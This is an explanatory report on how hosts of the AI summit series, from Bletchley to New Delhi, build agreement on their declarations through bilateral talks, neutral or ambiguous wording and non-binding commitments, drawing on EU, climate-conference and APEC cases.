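# How Hosts of AI Summits Reach Agreement: Bilateral Talks, Neutral Wording and Non-Binding Commitments

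## What are AI summits, and why is agreement at them hard to reach?

AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and usually publish a joint text at the end. The best-known summits form a series that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. The series is separate from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and from the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

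A summit's host is the government that convenes it, sets the agenda and drafts the declaration, a text issued in the name of the states listed under it. In the table below, an absentee is a government not on that list, even if it sent a delegation.

| Date | Host | Text | Endorsers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia |
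| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul), with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris), with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
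| 18–19 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Türkiye |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | | | |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | | | |

Published counts vary, mostly because countries join after the summits end. A note under *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records New Zealand's late addition. For Seoul, both figures come from the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China is missing even from the longer list, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries under the Paris statement, while Climate Action later counted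 61. The AI Impact Summit (2026) text published by India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries and two organisations. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards, which fits the final total of 91 in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the Geneva dates in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

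### A series without a rulebook

The AI summit series has no charter, permanent secretariat or voting rule. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a 2025 policy memo from the Oxford Martin School, called it an "improvised sequence of summits" and urged governments to give it a more formal structure. Little had changed by July 2026. The school's follow-up memo, *One Year Later*, found the same informal governance, host-driven agendas and ad hoc secretariat.

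A government becomes host largely by volunteering. Rösti mentioned Switzerland's interest while he was in Paris, and in June 2025 his government announced that it intended to host a summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It hoped to shape the debate on AI governance, draw attention to international law and fundamental rights, and strengthen Switzerland's standing as a research centre. In August 2026 it chose the summit's motto and its two priorities (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

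Hosts have used this freedom very differently. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, most of them with advanced AI industries. France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged in *France's AI Action Summit* that the larger guest list made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors, who promised more than €109 billion. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that India admitted 300,000 people and describes the result as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. A joint text is only one of a host's aims, and sometimes not the main one.

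The host also decides what counts as agreement. South Korea and Britain published one text for leaders and another for ministers, with different lists of supporting governments. France published its statement without the United States and Britain, two of the most important AI powers, and the French presidency told Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters that more countries might still join in the hours after the event. Under a consensus rule, one objector could have blocked the whole document. At these summits, an objector stays off the list, so the host can nearly always publish something. But the host cannot add a government without its consent, and a prominent absence is embarrassing. Caroli noted that the missing American and British names dominated the news from Paris.

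### Sherpas, endorsements and non-binding texts

Leaders leave the drafting of these texts to sherpas, officials who negotiate on their behalf. Typically the host circulates a draft, the sherpas consult ministries at home and send back changes, and the host decides which changes to accept. This can go on until shortly before the summit opens. EU governments received a revised New Delhi draft on 10 February 2026, eight days before the summit's leaders and ministers began to meet. In that draft, Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the number of countries was still blank, and the letters A, B and C stood where the endorsers' names would go.

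To join a treaty, a state usually signs it through a representative and later ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty normally becomes binding on that state only when it is ratified. To endorse a declaration, a government only has to agree that the host may list its name. People often call this "signing" too. The Paris list has the heading "Signatory countries", while the Bletchley list has only "The countries represented were", but this difference has no legal effect.

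Endorsement can still involve some procedure at home. Before the European Commission endorsed the Paris statement for the whole Union, member states had to approve it in a written vote, held from 5 February 2025 to the following evening. The notice of the result, Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), classed the text as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. Italy voted in favour but recorded a reservation, saying it would decide later whether to join a public-interest AI platform attached to the statement because it did not yet have enough details.

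A non-binding text creates no obligation under international law. No court could rule that a government breached it, so a government that ignores it risks only criticism and some loss of trust. Drafters show this mainly through their verbs. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "affirm" and "resolve", where a treaty would use "shall". The New Delhi declaration is more explicit and contains the word "voluntary" ten times.

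Governments nevertheless argue over such texts, and sometimes refuse to endorse them. One likely reason is that wording from one text is often reused in the next. The Paris statement refers to UN resolutions, a UNESCO recommendation, the G7's work on AI and the pledges from Bletchley and Seoul. A government that accepts a phrase may find it much harder to object to it a year later.

### What the main governments want

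The **United States** endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Joe Biden, and set up an AI Safety Institute after the first summit. Its position changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The United States did not endorse the Paris summit's statement, and Vice President JD Vance told leaders there that his country meant to keep its lead in AI and that hasty legislation could kill the technology. The administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, offered American chips and models as a foundation for other countries' "sovereign" AI, and repeated that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Brookings analysis describes this as a hint that Washington may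 accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new institutions.

Events later in 2026 also suggest that the United States objects much more to global rules than to talks between governments. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, although neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That month, Trump again dismissed global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

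**China** endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul ones. It presents itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation and wider access to AI, and it is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. A government with its own forum has less to lose by not endorsing another host's text, though China has so far kept taking part in the summits.

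The **European Union** has endorsed every main text in the series. It has a binding law, the AI Act, and since 2020 its policy has rested on fundamental rights and on "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI, terms that also appear in the Bletchley and Paris texts. It also worries about falling behind. In Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke mostly about investment and announced a €200 billion programme of public and private money. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, Commission representative Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. By then, as Tanner and colleagues also record, the EU was postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The EU wants summit texts that support its rules, but it is less sure than before about how fast to apply those rules.

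The **United Kingdom** founded the series to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit, and Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024. Seven months later, Britain did not sign the Paris summit's statement, partly because it found the text too weak on national security. Starmer's spokesperson said that Britain would sign only what was in its "national interest". Within days, the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but it remained concerned about dangerous capabilities. Before the New Delhi summit, it released a new International AI Safety Report, in which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence on risks from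 general-purpose AI. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

**Developing countries** are too varied to have a single position, but many ask first for access to computing power, connectivity, training and money. "Most developing nations find themselves left out in the cold," the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Paris summit. In 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. In consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking includes rich governments, so it is only indirect evidence of what poorer ones want. India, the first host from the Global South, opened the body of its declaration with a section on "Democratizing AI Resources". Nigeria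 and South Africa, which had endorsed the Paris statement, still do not appear on the list of countries endorsing the New Delhi declaration.

Agreement on a draft is hard to reach because governments want different things from it. A firm sentence on international governance may please the Chinese government, the EU and many African governments but lose the support of the United States. Long passages on catastrophic risk suited Britain in 2023 but offer little to a government that is still trying to connect its schools to the internet. Cutting both makes the text acceptable to more states, but some of them will think it hardly worth having.

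### Three tools and two tests

Hosts have three main ways to overcome this difficulty. They can hold bilateral consultations before the summit, talking privately with one government at a time to find out what it could accept and what would keep it away. They can use technology-neutral wording, which names no particular kind of system, technical threshold or developer, and avoid endorsing any one country's model of regulation. They can also keep commitments non-binding or flexible, so that each participant partly chooses what it takes on, as Italy did with the Paris platform.

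Whether the tools work depends on how success is measured. One measure is how many governments and companies endorse the text, and which ones, which anyone can check within days. The other is whether the text changes how governments and companies behave, which takes years to judge, often on ambiguous evidence. A list of endorsers is a poor guide to such changes. The United States never endorsed the Paris statement, yet in May 2026 its renamed institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Governments had encouraged this kind of testing at Bletchley, but no summit text obliged the United States to arrange it.

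## What does a host do in bilateral talks before a summit, and why should they help?

Bilateral talks cover attendance, the agenda and the wording of the final text. They can begin many months before a summit and continue into its last hours. Governments rarely publish what is said in them, and there is only fragmentary evidence from the AI summits. The European Union and the UN climate conferences, which are older, provide fuller evidence.

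### From the guest list to the list of endorsers

The host first needs to know who would come, at what rank, and whether one guest would keep another away. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* recounts that the United States left Israel out of its 1990 coalition against Iraq because formal Israeli membership might have put off Arab states. Britain's talks with Beijing before the Bletchley summit were also partly about attendance.

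The host then tries to learn which passages each government needs, which it merely likes, and which would stop it from endorsing the text. The EU does this routinely. The Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg drew on 33 interviews with leaders, ministers and senior officials for *Bargaining Power in the European Council* (2007). He found that in the weeks before an EU summit, the leader chairing it visits or receives every other head of government, a round diplomats call the *tour des capitales*. During the summit, the chair holds private meetings called "confessionals" for the same purpose.

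The host uses what it learns in these talks to draft a text and circulates it to the sherpas, who send back objections. In UN talks, drafters put square brackets around disputed wording, so the number of brackets roughly shows how much work is left. Trading changes is usually the slow part. If the host softens a verb for one government, it may lose the support of another, which then wants something in return, and the host may go back and forth between capitals several times.

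A government has its best chance to change the text in the earlier exchanges. The list of endorsers closes after the wording is settled, and by then a government can only accept the text or stay off the list.

### Why private talks can uncover an agreement

States often hide what they could accept. A government that admits it could live without a clause may lose the clause and get nothing in return. If it pretends to care, it can trade the concession for something else later. But when every government does this, talks can fail even though there is a text they could all accept. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, calls this "negotiation failure" and argues that states give the chair the job of preventing it.

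The chair has two advantages, private information and control of procedure. Governments tell it things in bilateral meetings that they would not tell each other, so it may be the only participant able to see where their positions overlap. The chair also decides how often negotiators meet, in what format and on which items. It can replace the competing proposals with a single negotiating text, so that everybody argues over the same wording.

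In this invented example, a host has drafted four clauses, which states A, B and C value as shown in the table. A state endorses the draft if the values it gives the clauses add up to zero or more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Development finance | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Reference to global governance | −5 | +2 | +1 |
| Voluntary wording | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total, full text** | −2 | 4 | 3 |
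| **Total without governance** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total without governance or testing** | 0 | 3 | 1 |

State A refuses the full text. It dislikes both the finance clause and the governance clause, so in an open meeting it might attack both while states B and C defended them. In private, the host can find out that the governance clause is A's main reason for refusing, and that B and C would still endorse the text without it. The host then drops that clause, and all three states join.

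Other versions would also win everyone's endorsement. If the host kept the governance clause and dropped finance instead, the totals would be 0, 1 and 1, which is worse for every state. If it dropped both governance and the voluntary wording, the totals would be 1, 2 and 3. C would like that text best, and a host that shared C's preferences could propose it without mentioning the alternative. In the other half of his theory, Tallberg expects chairs to be opportunists in this way, helping the others reach agreement and then steering them towards the one the chair prefers.

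The states can also be opportunistic, by lying about what a clause is worth to them. Suppose B tells the host that the testing clause is worth −4 to it, when it is really worth −1. Every version with testing that A would accept now seems to leave B below zero. The host therefore drops testing as well as governance, and the totals become 0, 3 and 1. B has gained one point by lying, while A has lost three and C has lost one. The same states endorse the text as before, but it no longer contains anything on safety.

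Private talks thus give a host more information, but some of it may be false, and A and C cannot challenge a claim they never hear. To judge B's claim, the host needs to know something about B's domestic politics.

### The negotiation at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a game at two tables. The negotiator bargains with foreign governments at one table (Level I) and needs support from people at home, such as ministries, legislators, parties and interest groups, at the other (Level II). A negotiator's "win-set" is all the agreements that would gain enough support at Level II. The parties can reach agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

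Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs, so his theory covers non-binding texts as well as treaties. Before a government endorses a summit declaration, its foreign ministry may have to persuade the ministries for industry, justice and security, or a coalition partner. The EU's written vote on the Paris AI statement, with Italy's reservation about the attached platform, was a small ratification in this sense.

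A large win-set makes agreement easier but weakens the negotiator, because the others can push for more. Negotiators therefore like to complain about their constraints at home and exaggerate them, as B did. Outsiders find such claims hard to check. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, Putnam's main case, negotiators usually misjudged each other's domestic politics. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant to accept a package of extra public spending. Only his closest advisers suspected that he wanted it and was letting foreign pressure help him overcome opponents in his own government.

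Before the same summit, President Jimmy Carter sent a leading senator, Robert Byrd, to Bonn to help convince Schmidt that Carter could not free American oil prices at once but could do so by 1981. Carter later explained his political problems to Schmidt at length in private, and Schmidt was convinced. Some American negotiators also invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports, because they favoured a tougher energy policy and were losing the argument at home. A host that listens well may learn from such talks who inside a government wants a disputed clause and what wording would help them.

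The host may also learn that a government would endorse a promise it cannot keep. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator intends to keep a promise but people at home block it. A host that mainly wants more endorsements has little reason to ask whether a government can keep its promise.

### Whom to approach first

A host with dozens of governments to consult must also decide what order to approach them in. The Program on Negotiation calls "allies first" an unreliable rule. Starting with allies is meant to build momentum, but an early list of close allies may look like a bloc to everyone else. The negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius suggest working backwards from the government whose agreement matters most, a method they call backward mapping. The Program on Negotiation's *Have you chosen the right counterpart?* sets out the steps. The negotiator lists everyone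 who might become involved and their interests, and estimates how hard, costly and valuable it would be to win each of them. The negotiator next works out who listens to whom and who owes whom a favour, then picks a final target and asks whose prior agreement would make that target most likely to accept.

A summit host that wants a large AI power to agree might first call a middle-sized government that the large power trusts. Or the host may go straight to the large power if nobody else will commit until they know its position.

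Formal theory gives no single answer on which government a host should approach first. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* (Muenster and Reisinger, 2026) models one negotiator who deals in turn with a stronger and a weaker party. The joint gain is highest when the negotiator starts with the stronger party, and the negotiator will choose that order if each party's deal harms the other. If each deal benefits the other party, the negotiator often does better by starting with the weaker one, even though the joint gain is then smaller. A summit host, however, holds many talks at once and must usually return to each government after the draft changes, so the two-party model probably applies better to the first few calls than to later ones.

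### What the European evidence supports

In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg tested his theory on the EU's Council Presidency, which passed from one member state to the next every six months. He examined six negotiations under five presidencies between 1999 and 2002. Two concerned the agenda: Germany's handling of a directive on car recycling, and Finland's campaign for a "Northern Dimension" in EU policy. In another two, Germany tried to broker a compromise on the EU budget, and France on treaty reform. In the last two, the presidency represented the member states in talks with outsiders, with Sweden negotiating over public access to EU documents and Denmark over the admission of new members.

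He chose cases where the government in the chair held a position near one end of the range, because such a government should find it harder to get its way and any shift towards its position would be easier to see. For each case he reconstructed the negotiation from documents and interviews, then asked whether the result would have been the same with another government in the chair. He concluded that the presidencies made agreement easier and also moved the outcome in their own favour, whether the country was large or small. They gave extra time to subjects they cared about and little or none to subjects they found awkward. As brokers, they used what they had heard in confessionals to choose among workable deals.

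Six cases cannot show how often this happens, and judging what another chair would have achieved is always partly guesswork. But statistical work on EU legislation points to the same conclusion. *The Council Presidency* (Warntjen, 2008) found that a member state benefits from holding the chair during the final stages of a law, after allowing for the voting rule, the type of proposal and the importance of the issue. A later review of the research, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, accepts that the chair has power over scheduling and proposals "at least to some extent and under certain conditions", but does not settle how large the effect is.

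The chair's power is also limited. In interviews for his 2007 study, Tallberg found that a state's economy, population, armed forces and administration mattered more to its influence than holding the chair. France, Germany and Britain tended to have the most influence whoever presided. It was interviewees from small and medium-sized states who ranked the chair as the most important source of power, since their states had fewer others.

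An AI summit host has more freedom than an EU presidency to keep the wording it likes, because it can publish without a government that objects. EU leaders normally need unanimity, which forces the chair to take every member's interests into account. But EU governments put up with a self-interested chair partly because their own turn will come. Most governments at an AI summit will never host one, so they have less reason to be patient, and they can leave without legal consequences.

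### The talks before the Paris climate conference

The UN climate conferences are the clearest case outside the EU. Tørstad (2026), in *How France Delivered COP21*, blames procedure for the poor outcome of the 2009 Copenhagen conference. The Danish presidency gathered about 28 countries to write the final text, then gave the full conference an hour to consider it. Several delegations called the process illegitimate, and the conference only "took note" of the text.

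An important part of the recovery took place without a host. On 12 November 2014, after months of private talks, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. On the old quarrel over how much more rich countries should do, they agreed that responsibilities would differ "in light of different national circumstances". Negotiators used the same words at the UN conference in Lima a month later, and again in the Paris Agreement. Because the two rivals could both defend this wording at home, it was much easier for other countries to accept. Tørstad advises future presidencies to get the major powers to settle their differences before the conference opens.

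France, which was to host the 2015 conference, meanwhile held its own talks. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, asked French ambassadors for monthly reports on climate policy and opinion in the countries where they served, according to The Irish Times' *Clinching Paris COP21 deal*. In June, France opened consultations in Bonn on what governments expected from Paris (UNFCCC's *COP 21/CMP 11 incoming-Presidency open-ended consultations*, 2015). From July, Fabius invited ministers to a series of informal meetings. At one, about 40 delegations, including 30 ministers, discussed the draft's overall balance, its ambition and the treatment of countries at different levels of development (IISD's *France hosts informal ministerial consultations*). These meetings let France try out ideas on the people who would later decide, though they could not replace the formal sessions.

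When the conference began, the draft still had 1,600 passages in brackets, meaning they were not yet agreed, as Fabius recalled in *How to run a climate COP* (Legendre and Couronne, 2023). Over the next two weeks, the French team held short bilateral meetings with every delegation and country group. Regional experts tracked each country's red lines and possible concessions. A Dutch negotiator told Tørstad that the French "did not say much" in these meetings, "but they were listening". New drafts came out each morning. France assigned some delegations that had obstructed earlier talks to draft passages on subjects they cared about.

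On the last day, one word in the final draft nearly undid the work. A sentence about rich countries' emission targets used "shall" where the American delegation had expected "should". A legal duty to meet such targets might have needed approval from the US Senate, which was unlikely to give it, so in Putnam's terms the word had pushed the text out of the American win-set. France called it a typing error. Some delegations wanted to reopen other points in return, and the French spent the next hours in hurried bilateral talks. Michael Jacobs, a former adviser to the British prime minister Gordon Brown, told Climate Home News, in *Foie gras, oysters and a climate deal*, that delegations either believed Fabius or did not want to upset him.

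The episode only partly fits Tallberg's theory. France had private information and controlled the text, but delegations seem to have accepted the correction largely because they trusted the chair. Tallberg himself describes this rival explanation, in which a chair persuades others through the legitimacy of its office and loses influence if they think it partisan. If this explanation is right, listening to everyone would help even if France learned nothing new.

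The talks were also only one of several differences between Copenhagen and Paris. By the Paris conference, six years later, clean energy had become cheaper, the two largest emitters had shifted their positions, and countries were setting their own national targets. Fulda (2016), in a French presentation on the conference, described the presidency's task as turning existing momentum into an agreement. The conference cannot be rerun with a worse host to test how much the host contributed.

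Copenhagen and Cancún make a closer comparison, because governments reached agreement in Cancún only a year after the Copenhagen talks collapsed. *The 'power of process'* argues that power and interests had hardly changed in that year, and that better management by the host and the UN explains much of the difference. This is stronger evidence than Paris alone, but Mexico, the host in Cancún, also had two advantages: it could build on what leaders had worked out in Copenhagen, and nobody wanted a second collapse. Good preparation therefore probably helps when an agreement is within reach, but the climate talks give no reason to think that a host can persuade governments to agree when their interests do not overlap.

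### Secrecy, strong states and late texts

Critics of bilateral talks object first to their secrecy. Parliaments, companies and campaigners cannot argue against a concession they do not know about. Diplomats reply that publicity makes compromise harder. According to Putnam, this is because it draws in groups that care less whether the talks fail. But some deals depend on secrecy because people would reject them if they knew. Putnam also mentions the American negotiations with Iran over arms and hostages, which collapsed as soon as they became public.

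A host can keep talks private and still publish the results. After ministerial talks on climate finance and related subjects in September 2015, France and Peru released a summary that recorded "a unanimous call for better transparency on climate finance" (IISD, 2015). Still, on 7 December, in the second week of the Paris conference, many developing countries asked for open, party-led negotiations on the text itself, according to Ajit in *Call for Party-driven, text-based negotiations for Paris agreement*.

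Private talks may also favour powerful states. A host will spend more time on a government whose absence would make headlines, and will probably give it more in return. Tallberg's interviews support this concern. As the EU grew, its members settled more questions before summits and left the hardest ones to small informal groups that the large states dominated. One-to-one meetings can still help a small delegation by giving it the host's full attention, which it rarely gets in a hall with a hundred others, but only if the host meets everyone, as France did, and the small state's objections can still change the draft.

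By the time a small state sees the text, the host may already have settled the difficult passages with the large powers and be unwilling to change them. Copenhagen was an extreme case, but the revised New Delhi draft also reached EU governments late. A government with one or two officials working on AI would struggle to consult its ministries in the time left. The obvious remedy is to send drafts early and often, but Tørstad warns that an inclusive process needs a large and expert team. France had one of the world's biggest diplomatic networks, but a host with fewer diplomats may have to choose between hearing every government briefly and negotiating properly with the few whose endorsement it most wants.

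## What does technology-neutral wording achieve, and what does it cost?

A host learns from its bilateral talks which phrases would stop a government from signing, and must then replace them. Hosts often choose technology-neutral wording, which avoids naming specific systems, thresholds or developers. Regulators also use the term, but in a stricter sense.

### Neutral rules and neutral diplomacy

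A technology-neutral law applies whatever technique people use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, protects personal data in a paper filing system as well as in a cloud database, so nobody can avoid it by changing equipment. Its duties are still binding, and a regulator can fine a company that breaches them.

A summit host wants wording that governments with different industries and laws will all accept. American companies train many of the largest models, most countries mainly buy access to them, and the EU has a detailed law, but all these governments can agree to promote "responsible" AI. Such wording is usually vague about both the technology and the duty, though it can be vague about only one of them. "Every AI developer will publish its safety tests" is a demanding commitment that names no specific technology, while "Developers of models trained on more than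 100,000 chips may wish to consider testing" is technically precise but commits developers to almost nothing.

The EU AI Act contains a technical threshold of the kind that summit texts avoid. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but both it and the Commission know what the threshold is.

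Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and such figures become outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability with less of it. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the number. A summit declaration has no such procedure, and the next host may not want to reopen the question.

A declaration that included a numerical threshold would also have copied one power's policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold as high as either of these would have put most of the burden on the few countries whose companies train the largest models.

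Technology-neutral wording also becomes outdated, though usually more slowly than wording that names specific technologies. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified systems mainly by their intended use. General-purpose models have no single use, so legislators had to add separate rules for them during the negotiations.

### Defining the frontier by capability

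The drafters at Bletchley had to identify the systems that worried them without setting a numerical threshold. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and added some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. The definition does not mention any company, country or quantity of computation, so it covers even a cheap model from an unknown laboratory if that model is capable enough.

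But the definition gives no way to measure capability, and readers can take "today's" in two ways. If it means November 2023, the standard stays at the level of that month's best models, which many ordinary models had passed by 2026. If it means the day someone reads the text, the frontier always consists of a handful of models. A government that wanted to spare a domestic developer could choose the reading that did so. The governments at Bletchley could leave the question open because no legal duty depended on the answer.

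### Deliberate ambiguity

Drafters sometimes choose a phrase because they expect governments to interpret it in different ways, a practice diplomats call constructive ambiguity. For example, in 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which each could defend at home.

The best example in texts on AI is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The phrase is in the titles of Biden's executive order and a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. One government may take "safe" to mean that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Another may take it to mean that a driverless car will stop for pedestrians, or that a chatbot will not spread views the authorities dislike. "Secure" can refer to hackers or to dependence on foreign suppliers. In EU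 documents "trustworthy" includes respect for fundamental rights, while elsewhere it may only mean reliable. The UN resolution explains the phrase mostly with more adjectives, such as "human-centric", "ethical" and "inclusive".

Translation leaves even more room for different interpretations. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In July 2026 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China and Russia, held a high-level forum on AI in Chengdu. The Chinese text of the forum's statement (APEC, 2026) encourages AI development that puts *anquan* first. A reader could take this to mean protection from accidents, attackers or threats to the state.

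An ambiguous phrase can give officials a reason to keep meeting, and they may later agree on something more exact, but it can also postpone a dispute. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". All 15 members voted for the resolution, partly because the English text did not specify whether it meant all the territories, and governments still disagree about whether it did.

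### The "super intelligence" question

In 2026 the name of the technology became a diplomatic question. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". On 29 September he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to use his term but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost everything, but the administration's usage also covers simple systems such as spam filters.

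A few days before the order, the White House said that China had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", as Berkowitz reported. This was part of the two governments' agreement to open a dialogue. But Chinese officials and state media kept using the older name. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of APEC's senior officials, spoke to journalists about "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Four days later, the state news agency Xinhua's review of the APEC summit, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人会议周巡礼* (2026), still used *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Whatever China agreed to may apply only to documents it writes with the United States.

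"Super intelligence" is as broad as "AI", but a host could hardly treat it as neutral because using it would look like adopting Washington's vocabulary. The term's older meaning would also cause confusion. If a declaration promised to keep super intelligence under human control, one government might think of a future machine and another of software its tax office already uses. Similarly, the agreement between the United States and China provides for a channel to discuss "SI incidents", but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it.

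### From "AI" to "digital and emerging technologies"

APEC's recent texts show how much the wording can change within a year. Leaders met in Gyeongju, South Korea, in 2025 and in Shenzhen, China, in 2026, and both times they adopted a text about technology alongside their main text.

| Date and place | Text | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025, Gyeongju | Leaders' AI Initiative (2026–2030) | In the title and from the first sentence |
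| 1 November 2025, Gyeongju | Leaders' declaration | In the second paragraph, as an example of a transformative technology |
| 23 July 2026, Chengdu | Digital and AI ministerial statement | In the theme, beside "digital technologies" |
| 24 July 2026, Chengdu | AI forum's Statement on Promoting AI Development | In the title and throughout |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook | Once in the English sections on trade, connectivity and innovation, in the name of the 2025 initiative |
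| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Leaders' Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies | Once, in the name of the 2025 initiative |

The opening sentence of the Shenzhen technology statement closely resembles the second sentence of the Gyeongju initiative. In the Gyeongju initiative, APEC (2025) described its members as well placed to harness "the strategic potential of AI". In the Shenzhen statement, APEC (2026) referred instead to the potential of "the digital economy and digital and emerging technologies". Both sentences then include a promise to "improve the living standards of the population, and empower our people and businesses". The body of the Shenzhen statement contains "digital and emerging technologies" 14 times, sometimes in awkward phrases such as "digital and emerging technologies literacy".

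APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026) listed artificial intelligence among the subjects on which China, the host, wanted an outcome in August. Two days before the leaders adopted their texts, EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) described a Chinese draft on AI that called for "safe and trusted development". If this account is accurate and the draft became the Shenzhen statement, its content changed as well as its name. The adopted statement contains no such call, and the only safety it mentions is "occupational safety and health". In the Shenzhen Outlook, however, APEC (2026) encourages members to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies".

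The Chinese version of that last passage names AI. In a copy of APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) on the technology site TMTPost, the sentence refers to the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The difference could come from an earlier draft or a translator's choice. The Shenzhen texts contain no reason for preferring the broader phrase.

Unlike the AI summits, APEC works by consensus, so one member can keep a word out of a text. Xinhua reports that the leaders adopted their declaration unanimously. The declaration's wording is broad, but the same 21 members had accepted the Gyeongju initiative, with AI in its title, a year earlier, so a broader name was not always necessary for agreement.

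The broader phrase makes the statement harder to check. An APEC working group is to continue the work, and senior officials will report on it every year. But a government could offer a course in online banking and correctly report it as training in digital and emerging technologies. The reports may therefore list many activities without showing whether anyone has prepared workers for AI.

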